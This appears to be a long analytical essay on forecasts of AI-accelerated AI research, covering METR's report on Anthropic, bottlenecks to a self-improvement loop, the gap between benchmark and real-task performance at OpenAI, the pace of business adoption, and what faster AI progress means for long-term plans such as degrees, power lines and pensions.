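The methods mostly agree, but they share much of their evidence. The first four extend recent trends, and several of them rely on staff surveys and Anthropic's internal data. METR's report influenced the forecasters more than any other single source. If Anthropic's recent pace doesn't last, several of the dates will be too early. If automation speeds up progress further, the dates may be too late, because most of the simple methods don't account for that.

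The simulation gives the earliest date, which is also the hardest to trust. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, based on the assumptions of project head Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. To get the new forecast, the team kept only the simulated futures in which this happened. This treats METR's estimate as correct and bases the rest of the forecast on a small and unusual set of runs. But when a measurement is both uncertain and very surprising, the true value is probably somewhat closer to what people expected. METR's own range for the overall speed-up starts at 1.3. When the team also required the simulated speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for what was wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion.

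The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated, though METR later reported this kind of speed-up. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought AI would need an 80% time horizon of one year, rather than three, to automate coding. At his estimated doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

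Others also underestimated the speed-up. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These forecasters have therefore moved their dates earlier in response to the evidence from 2026, but a forecast that moves by a year or more within months can't support a plan that depends on a particular year.

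### What could weaken the loop

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the reasons, so outsiders cannot examine them. Public evidence suggests several places where the loop could weaken.

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most would have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether good judgment can replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. Researchers have tried to estimate this from how companies divided their spending between staff and chips, but the results are inconclusive.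 The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a shortage of chips would slow the loop rather than stop it.

AI agents also run out of easy improvements faster than people do. In a METR experiment from July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train quickly. Each 1% speed-up took human contributors about $2,500 of labour. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the apples within easy reach and then finding few more. However, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and a more capable model may make more progress.

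Some improvements can happen only once. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, engineering can at most double its speed. If training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes one almost free, the total cost nearly halves, and further progress depends on the other step. Such limits could cause growth spurts, in which the loop is stronger than 1 for a while and then weakens.

Many algorithms may also need ever larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If better algorithms help mainly in bigger runs, automating the research without adding chips would bring much less progress than the feedback loop suggests. But companies may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they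 would have had reason to look for different methods.

Data could also become scarce. Better data may account for much of what looks like progress in algorithms, and filtering a collection of web pages more carefully mostly helps once. Companies can produce new data by letting models practise on tasks and learn from the results, and AI can help build the tasks. This works best for tasks whose results can be checked, so a data shortage would probably affect those tasks last.

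Money and electricity matter even if the software loop is strong. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute, which combines the effects of more chips and better algorithms, by about 11 a year. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would multiply by only 4.5 a year. It would double at about 60% of the old pace, so a four-month doubling time for AI capability would lengthen to between six and seven months, or longer if fewer new chips also meant fewer experiments. Spending that grows 2.5 times a year rises almost a hundredfold in five years, which no company or economy can finance for long unless AI generates the revenue.

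So far, investors rather than customers have supplied most of the money. But if AI earns more as it improves, the revenue buys chips that improve it further, which creates another loop. This could push the total strength above 1 even if the software loop stays below 1. Todd thinks the open question is whether Anthropic can keep growing its revenue about tenfold a year once it earns most of the industry's revenue. The revenue loop is also slower than the software loop, because chips and power stations take time to build and people can block them. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

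Another argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, which did much to make reasoning models possible. It began as a tiny part of training, so companies could expand it quickly without spending much more overall. For instance, if its share of training compute rose from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning would grow 50-fold within the same budget. After that, it could grow only as fast as the budget. On this view, the steeper trend since 2024 is a one-time gain, and the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. The gain would remain after the slowdown. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings.

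The philosopher Toby Ord similarly thinks that much of models' recent progress comes from letting them compute for longer while they answer (during inference). He expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027. Longer computation adds to the cost of every answer, so this kind of progress gets expensive sooner than better training does.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared by autumn 2026. Epoch's index of public models was still rising at 14 points a year, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. This counts against the earliest version of the argument, in which reinforcement learning would reach its limits in 2026, but it does not yet test Ord's version.

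Genewein and colleagues write that if the feedback loop from automated AI research is strong enough, growth rates would rise as capability rises. In nature, this kind of growth hits limits long before it reaches the infinity its formula predicts, and the curve flattens into an S. They consider it unknown when automated AI research would hit such limits. The curve could flatten after one more doubling or after ten, and its early part looks the same either way.

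### What the forecasters disagree about

Even some people who take the loop seriously forecast slower progress. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave it 8%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

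| Forecast | What would have to happen | Chance or date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) by 2029 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
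| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | likely in 2027 |
| thezvi, after METR's report | The same | under 50% in 2027 |

Only the last two rows directly conflict, and only slightly. The other rows are about different events. The panel's question was about the pace of progress, and tripling that pace would still exceed METR's central estimate for Anthropic. So METR's report doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong, although it makes 8% look low.

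Even if AI could replace all of a company's researchers, progress could still slow down if a lack of chips held back experiments or good ideas became scarce quickly enough. Someone can therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still doubt that an explosion of progress would follow. Self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation, because AI that only assists people can strengthen the feedback loop enough.

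Two forecasters who expect the same things can also seem to disagree because only one of them assumes that nobody slows development down. Suppose one gives a 60% chance to 2027 on that assumption, but also sees a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. Their overall chance is 45%, the same as that of a forecaster who simply says 45%.

Other disagreements are about facts, and better data could reduce them. People differ on how much research improves with each ECI point, how far AI can replace experiments, and whether other companies are speeding up like Anthropic. If companies published how much they spend on experiments and on running AI agents, we could estimate the strength of the loop much more precisely. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that METR's redacted report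 "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some of the evidence, taken at face value, points to extreme superintelligence within a year, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

Forecasters also disagree about how far an acceleration in AI research would spread. The loop depends on AI being good at finding better algorithms, and much of that work can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to checkable work is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI could then improve very fast at programming, mathematics and its own training, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Lifland and colleagues expect a much smaller gap, since they give roughly even odds that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

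## Do faster gains on tests mean faster change in real work and the economy?

Gains on tests have so far changed work quickly inside AI companies and slowly almost everywhere else. This is partly because AI does worse on real work tasks than on benchmarks, and partly because most firms use far less AI than they could. But if AI's performance on real tasks trails its test results by a constant factor, real work changes later but just as fast. It changes more slowly than the tests suggest only if that gap keeps widening.

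### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

The most detailed public figures on real tasks come from OpenAI, whose researchers hand much of their work to coding agents (AI programs that carry out a task over many steps). According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working on their own in October 2026 completed an estimated 46% of tasks judged to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks judged to take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

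Success depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
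| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Programming is among AI's strongest fields on tests, yet writing code for running models comes last here. This may be partly because test problems usually stand alone, while this code has to fit into a large system that many people keep changing. Research also needs several of these steps in a row. If an agent must launch a training run, monitor it and analyse the results, and its chances of success at each step are independent, it would complete all three unaided only 16% of the time (0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58).

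The success rates are rough. In OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Work that is hard to judge is probably left out more often, so even these real tasks lean towards work that is easy to check. OpenAI also counted tasks as successful when people had stepped in to help, which happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

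Part of the rise since March may not come from better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could distort the trend in either direction. Success rates would rise even with the same model if researchers learned which tasks suit an agent, but would understate progress if researchers delegated harder tasks as models improved. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which suggests the second effect.

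An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if failures do little harm. A researcher can start several agents at once and keep only the results that work. In a small poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. To keep their agents for three months, researchers typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. During 2026, attendance also fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held to help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

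### Where a 33-fold gap comes from

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Projections from benchmarks give roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

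Some of this gap may arise because the estimates time different people. METR's task lengths are for people new to the work, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the estimates at OpenAI and Google are for insiders, a nine-hour task on METR's scale might take 30 minutes to two hours on theirs. Naam accepts that this difference could account for a gap of up to tenfold. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves AI three or four times worse on real tasks than on tests.

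Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap sensitive to failures that have little to do with the model. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or a tool breaks. If this ruins 15% of all tasks, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, tasks would have to be about a fifth as long for the agent to succeed that often. Naam raised his figure for OpenAI to allow for such failures, and says his conclusions hardly depend on the size of the adjustment.

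The rest of the gap fits METR's own description of its tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the founding study's list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result would be. Few tasks require an AI to use a scarce resource efficiently or penalize it for a single mistake, and none involve other agents. Lee adds that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the 50% success threshold is the bigger problem, because a graph of tasks that AI completes half the time doesn't show what it can do reliably.

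The same pattern shows up outside AI companies. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that leading models outperform human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark, but score below 20% when they have to replicate published astrophysics research. On a test of working with scientific papers, the best system got 39% right, compared with 84% for people with doctorates. There is hardly any evidence on real work in medicine. Of more than 500 studies of clinical AI, nearly half used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

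### A delay or a slowdown?

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If capability doubles every four months and the gap stays the same, AI will do at work in 20 months what it does on tests today. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can overcome such gaps quickly, but his stronger claim is that the gap is widening. He points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

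As a rough check, the table below applies METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published percentages for the two groups of tasks. It shows the length of task that agents could complete at three success rates. The calculation treats the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each group on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
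|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal capabilities index since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling time of about 3.7 months. Progress on real tasks kept up with the index at a success rate of 35%, fell somewhat behind at 50%, and almost stopped at 80%.

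The three rows differ because agents improved most on the longest tasks. In March, doubling the length of a task cut the success rate nearly in half, from 23% to 13%. In October, it cut the rate by about a quarter, from 46% to 35%. The curve suggests that agents still failed many short tasks.

The last row agrees with Naam, but it is fragile because it uses results on tasks of several hours to estimate success on tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate on the longest tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% length of 36 minutes and a doubling time under five months. A slightly worse result on long tasks would have made progress on short ones look four times as fast. A change in what researchers delegate could easily move a rate by five points.

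Impossible tasks and broken tools can explain a widening gap only if they become more common. If they ruin the same share of tasks every month, they shorten the 80% horizon by the same factor every month, without changing its doubling time. The difference between newcomers and insiders also stays roughly constant. A widening gap would mean that models' reliability is growing more slowly than the length of the tasks they can complete.

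The evidence therefore shows a long delay, with some widening at a success rate of 50%. It suggests stronger widening at 80%, but seven months of data from one company can't establish that. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't show a trend. The relevant row depends on the user. A programmer who checks everything anyway can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time, and with a doubling time of five months, the tasks such an agent can do would get 28 times longer in two years. A hospital or a bank may need far more than 80% success before it lets an agent work alone. If reliability doubles only every 19 months, the tasks it could hand over would get 2.4 times longer over the same two years.

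Faster work inside OpenAI has also not yet led to clearly faster progress in its models. Infobae reports that in October its researchers ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per person per day, 11 times as much as in May. Yet the gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's index is only slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI measured for the whole industry, and the two indices use different tests. This is weak evidence that the agents aren't helping, because the 16.4 points are an average since August 2025, mostly from before the surge in use, and ideas that agents helped develop in October will go into later models.

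### Work that no program can score

Success rates are hardest to get for work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research question or noticing that a result is misleading. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the models have improved. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These grades show the direction of progress, but they have no unit, so one can't calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

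In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, a group led by Princeton researchers tested judgement over a longer period. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave AI agents the same questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for models and computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online.

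The original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the agents' early ideas had impressed them, but the agents dropped these ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day the agents had given up their most ambitious goals, and they never fundamentally changed direction after that. An AI reviewer pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of looking for better findings. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

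Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may prefer their own approach. But the behaviour in the logs doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste. The agents knew about the problems and had time and money left, so more time or money would probably not have helped much. This failure differs from running out of steps on a long task, and a longer time horizon may not fix it.

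People also still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. Researchers there credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, according to Infobae. By the time of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, pretraining staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One of them had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later stages of training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

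If judgement improves more slowly than coding, it takes up a growing share of the work. OpenAI expects this in its own research, with the tasks that are hardest to automate becoming the main bottlenecks. Results on coding tests could then keep doubling while the whole job barely speeds up.

### Why adoption takes longer than invention

Even if an AI did every real task as well as it does on tests, it would change the economy only once people used it. The best-known argument that adoption will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the experiment with the two papers. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades.

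They argue that AI affects the economy in three steps, each slower than the last. Researchers invent new methods, which can happen very fast. Companies then turn the methods into products, which takes longer because developers have to make each product reliable for a particular use. Adoption takes longest, because workers have to learn new skills, organisations have to redesign their procedures, and laws and social norms have to adjust. A better model speeds up the first step but does little for the other two. In areas such as medicine, where errors can kill, people have good reason to test each use slowly.

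Electric motors illustrate the last step. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came when they put a small motor on each machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. They had to rebuild their factories and retrain their workers, which took about 40 years, and better motors would not have shortened that time much.

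AI research is an exception to this argument. OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents 11-fold in about five months because they know the technology, have access to it before anyone else and can change their own procedures. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs adoption by just a handful of companies. Slow adoption elsewhere could stop it only by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

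The argument also weakens as AI requires fewer changes to the organisation using it. A firm must redesign its procedures to use a tool that does a fifth of many jobs. It might need to change much less for an AI that joins meetings, asks questions and does a whole job like a remote employee. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted a limit of this kind in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 essay they wrote with their critics at the AI Futures Project. The two sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. They also agreed that such an AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They therefore disagree mainly about when such an AI will exist and how quickly anyone will put it to use.

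### Adoption, profits and software releases

American firms have adopted AI slowly compared with its progress on tests. In US Census surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, the share would double in 28 months. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A curve of this shape fitted to these two figures would reach half of all firms after another three years and four months, and 90% after nine years. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would double ten times before half of all firms used AI.

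This measure misses some changes because it counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or agents run half of its operations. It also counts a bakery the same as a large bank, and large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year before.

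McKinsey found no matching rise in the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit, which stayed at 37%. AI may not be doing much for these firms, or profits may be the last place where a benefit appears, because reorganisation costs money before it brings any in and competition can force firms to pass gains on to customers as lower prices. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, describes how a new technology can at first lower measured productivity, because firms spend on training and new procedures that statistics don't count as investment. McKinsey's question also doesn't distinguish a firm that gained 1% from one that gained 20%.

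Software should be the first industry to benefit from AI. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

Both numbers can be right if coding originally took up about 36% of the time spent on a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, with the rest of the work unchanged, would then raise releases by 30%. The other 64% of the time goes into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. On these assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. To go further, AI would have to speed up the other work, more of which depends on judgement and on other people.

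The flat downloads suggest another limit, which is the time people have to use software. More programs may just compete for the same hours, in which case extra output adds little value even after firms have adopted AI and overcome their internal bottlenecks. But download counts exclude software that companies write for their own use, which AI has made much cheaper.

### Why revenue tells a different story

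The revenue of AI companies is growing far faster than the number of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was near $70 billion in late September 2026. That would be a doubling about every five months. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, a source told Reuters. ChatGPT's weekly users also doubled between February and October 2025, to 800 million, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

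Both trends can be real at once, because existing customers can buy much more. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices customers pay, and $2,400 worth by October. Usage roughly quadrupled in about two months without any new adopters. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day. If customers behave similarly, a small group of firms, many of them in software, can account for most of the growth in revenue while the average firm changes little.

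Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than test scores because customers are spending their own money. But it measures what they expect to gain, and some may be experimenting. The two reported figures total about $135 billion a year worldwide. That is under 0.5% of the US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year, so an effect on national statistics would be hard to see. If the revenue tripled every year, it would exceed $1.2 trillion after two years and $3.6 trillion after three. Planners therefore can't learn much from slow-moving statistics on growth or employment about how large the effect will be three years later.

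The average customer of an ordinary company may notice little of AI's progress. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, writes in Mint that AI may solve a famous problem in mathematics, but his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a failed transfer. He thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly overall, and that the AI they can use is still modest. He also expects pressure for faster adoption, because AI companies need revenue to pay for their computing. Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. The engineers can supply the model and also help redesign the work, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowest.

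### How unused capability can arrive all at once

When AI improves faster than people adopt it, unused capability builds up. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) gives an early example. Computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and "not much about the world changed".

A firm that adopts late can skip the earlier versions of AI, so at the same rate of AI progress, a firm that reviews its use of AI less often makes a bigger change each time. An insurer might review its use every two years and, at one review, allow AI to do tasks of up to 15 minutes. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold by the next review, and the insurer could then allow tasks of 16 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it could allow tasks of 2.7 hours. Its employees would see no change for two years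 and then a very large one.

One firm's jump wouldn't disrupt an economy, and if thousands of firms held their reviews in different months, total adoption would still rise smoothly. It rises suddenly only when something makes many firms adopt at the same time. They may all need the same level of reliability, for example, and a new model may be the first to reach it. A regulator or an insurer may approve a use that firms had been waiting for. Competition can have the same effect. Rajan argues that if a few banks get much better chatbots, the others will have to follow.

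Price is another possible trigger. An agent budget of $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000 over a working year, more than almost any firm would spend on top of an employee's salary. Cost alone therefore puts much of what AI can do at OpenAI out of reach elsewhere. If the price fell tenfold, the bill would be $60,000, and the same use could then pay for itself in many offices at about the same time. But Rajan points out that a slowdown in building data centres would make AI more expensive and give firms more time before replacing employees made financial sense.

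A large stock of unused AI capability doesn't always lead to a sudden jump in use. Factories' switch to electric motors took decades after the motors were ready, because each owner had to rebuild. The speed of adoption depends on why firms are waiting. If current models are too unreliable, a new one can fix that within weeks, and a price cut or a change in the rules can remove other obstacles just as fast. Training staff and redesigning procedures takes each firm months or years, unless AI becomes good enough to do much of that work too. A firm that has already reorganised around AI, perhaps with a weaker model, can switch to a better one almost immediately. Pilot projects that bring no profit today may therefore shorten the delay later, and the next wave of adoption could be much faster than the first.

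## What happens to long-term plans when AI may double several times before they finish?

Slow adoption gives planners some protection from fast progress in AI, but they don't know how long that protection will last or what AI will be able to do when it ends. The problem is worse for longer plans, because even a small error in the estimated doubling time makes a forecast of AI capability less accurate with each month it looks ahead.

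### How a small error becomes a large one

A student's degree or a company's investment may take four years to complete. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 116 times as long at the end of those four years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, it will be 10,000 times as long. Roughly halving the doubling time therefore makes the final time horizon nearly 90 times as long.

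Over L months, forecasts with doubling times T₁ and T₂ come to differ by a factor of

2^(L/T₁ − L/T₂)

If two forecasts start from the same point but assume doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months, the ratio between them doubles about every 7.4 months. They differ threefold after one year, ninefold after two, and about 70,000-fold after ten. METR's own recent estimates, 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, give forecasts that differ almost 40-fold after four years.

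The same disagreement looks much smaller when expressed in dates. On the fast path, AI reaches the slow path's four-year end point after about two years and one month, so the student would encounter that level of AI halfway through the degree instead of at graduation. It is therefore easier to estimate when AI will pass a given level than how far it will have come by a given date.

These multiples describe measured capability; output and jobs can change much more slowly. Starting from a one-hour horizon, AI would become able to do tasks that take about three working weeks on the slow path and about five working years on the fast path. The difference matters most for work whose length falls between the two. If test results carried over to real work, someone whose projects take six months would face competition from AI only on the fast path.

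### What different plans assume about AI

Most long-term plans contain an assumption about AI, even if nobody wrote it down. The plan lengths below are typical or illustrative, and the numbers of doublings are based on the same two doubling times.

| Plan | Length | Doublings on the slow and fast paths | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | about 2 years to build | 3.4 or 6.7 | Demand will grow fast enough to pay for the chips before newer ones replace them |
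| US federal budget | about 2.5 years from first drafts to the end of the year it covers | 4.3 or 8.3 | Employment and tax revenue will stay close to their recent trends |
| Bachelor's degree | 4 years | 6.9 or 13.3 | Employers will pay for the skills at graduation and for decades afterwards |
| Long power line or nuclear plant | often 10 years or more | at least 17 or 33 | Customers will need the electricity in the same place for decades |
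| Pension | about 60 years from first contribution to last payment | too many to mean anything | People will work until about 65, and investments will earn roughly what they used to |

Some of these plans depend on each other but move at different speeds. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, in an existing factory building in Memphis. Developers proposed the SunZia power line between New Mexico and Arizona in 2006 and started building it in 2023. The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two more reactors in 2008, and the second began commercial operation in 2024. A utility that plans a power line for today's data centres may finish it several generations of chips later.

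The plans also depend on conflicting assumptions. An investor in data centres needs AI to spread quickly, while a pension fund that assumes people's working lives will stay much as they are today needs AI to change employment slowly. Someone who saves for a pension and owns shares in a data-centre company needs both to happen.

A plan's length is a poor guide to its risk, because some plans are easier to change than others. The US Congressional Budget Office projects the budget ten years ahead, but Congress can pass a different budget every year. A student can switch subjects but loses some time. The owner of a half-built reactor can only finish it or write off the money already spent.

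Counting doublings isn't useful for the longest plans. Spending on chips can't grow at its present rate for decades, so neither path is likely to last that long. A pension depends on where progress slows and how much the economy has changed by then.

### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening within ten years. People would fly nonstop across the Pacific in late 1925 and walk on the moon in mid-1929. Scientists would discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic bomb test. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision made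 within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. To show the effect, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century's technology arriving at its normal pace while people are awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

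Their example of a fixed schedule is the approval of a COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology changed ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now. The four years between elections, or between the start and end of a degree, would bring 40 years' worth.

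*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives a reason to expect such a decade even if AI never starts a self-sustaining loop of self-improvement. The argument starts from the point when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, which the paper says will probably happen within two decades. In the cautious scenario, training runs can no longer grow, but each year algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. AI's research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

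A century of progress in a decade would take much less, about a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or only about 1.9-fold a year. These figures already allow for discoveries getting harder and for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at once.

The cautious scenario may still be too optimistic about algorithms, which could improve more slowly once training runs stop growing. Even if algorithms didn't improve at all, growth in computing power would raise research effort about 1,000-fold in ten years. That is enough to meet the 600-fold requirement, but not the 10,000-fold one that MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt to allow for physical experiments.

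The main objection is that those experiments limit how fast discovery can go. A drug trial takes time however clever its designers are, and laboratories need equipment and people to run it. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of the time a discovery needs, and nobody can shorten the wait, then even infinitely fast thinking would make discovery only ten times as fast. The argument requires a tenfold speedup, so a field that spends a larger share of its time waiting would fall short.

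MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance by more than a century while particle physics barely moved. Researchers with abundant AI could also design better experiments, replace some with simulations and reuse old data. This is a good reply about technology as a whole, but it is less helpful for planning a power station. If software advanced by a century while construction advanced by ten years, demand for electricity would change much faster than the means of supplying it.

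### Do investors expect explosive growth?

Investors stake money on the distant future, so their behaviour might show how likely they think such a decade is. In an essay first posted in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish look for evidence of this in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save, so either expectation should raise long-term rates.

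A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, σ is how much they want to keep their consumption even over time, and g is economic growth. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the economy soon, or else that markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit.

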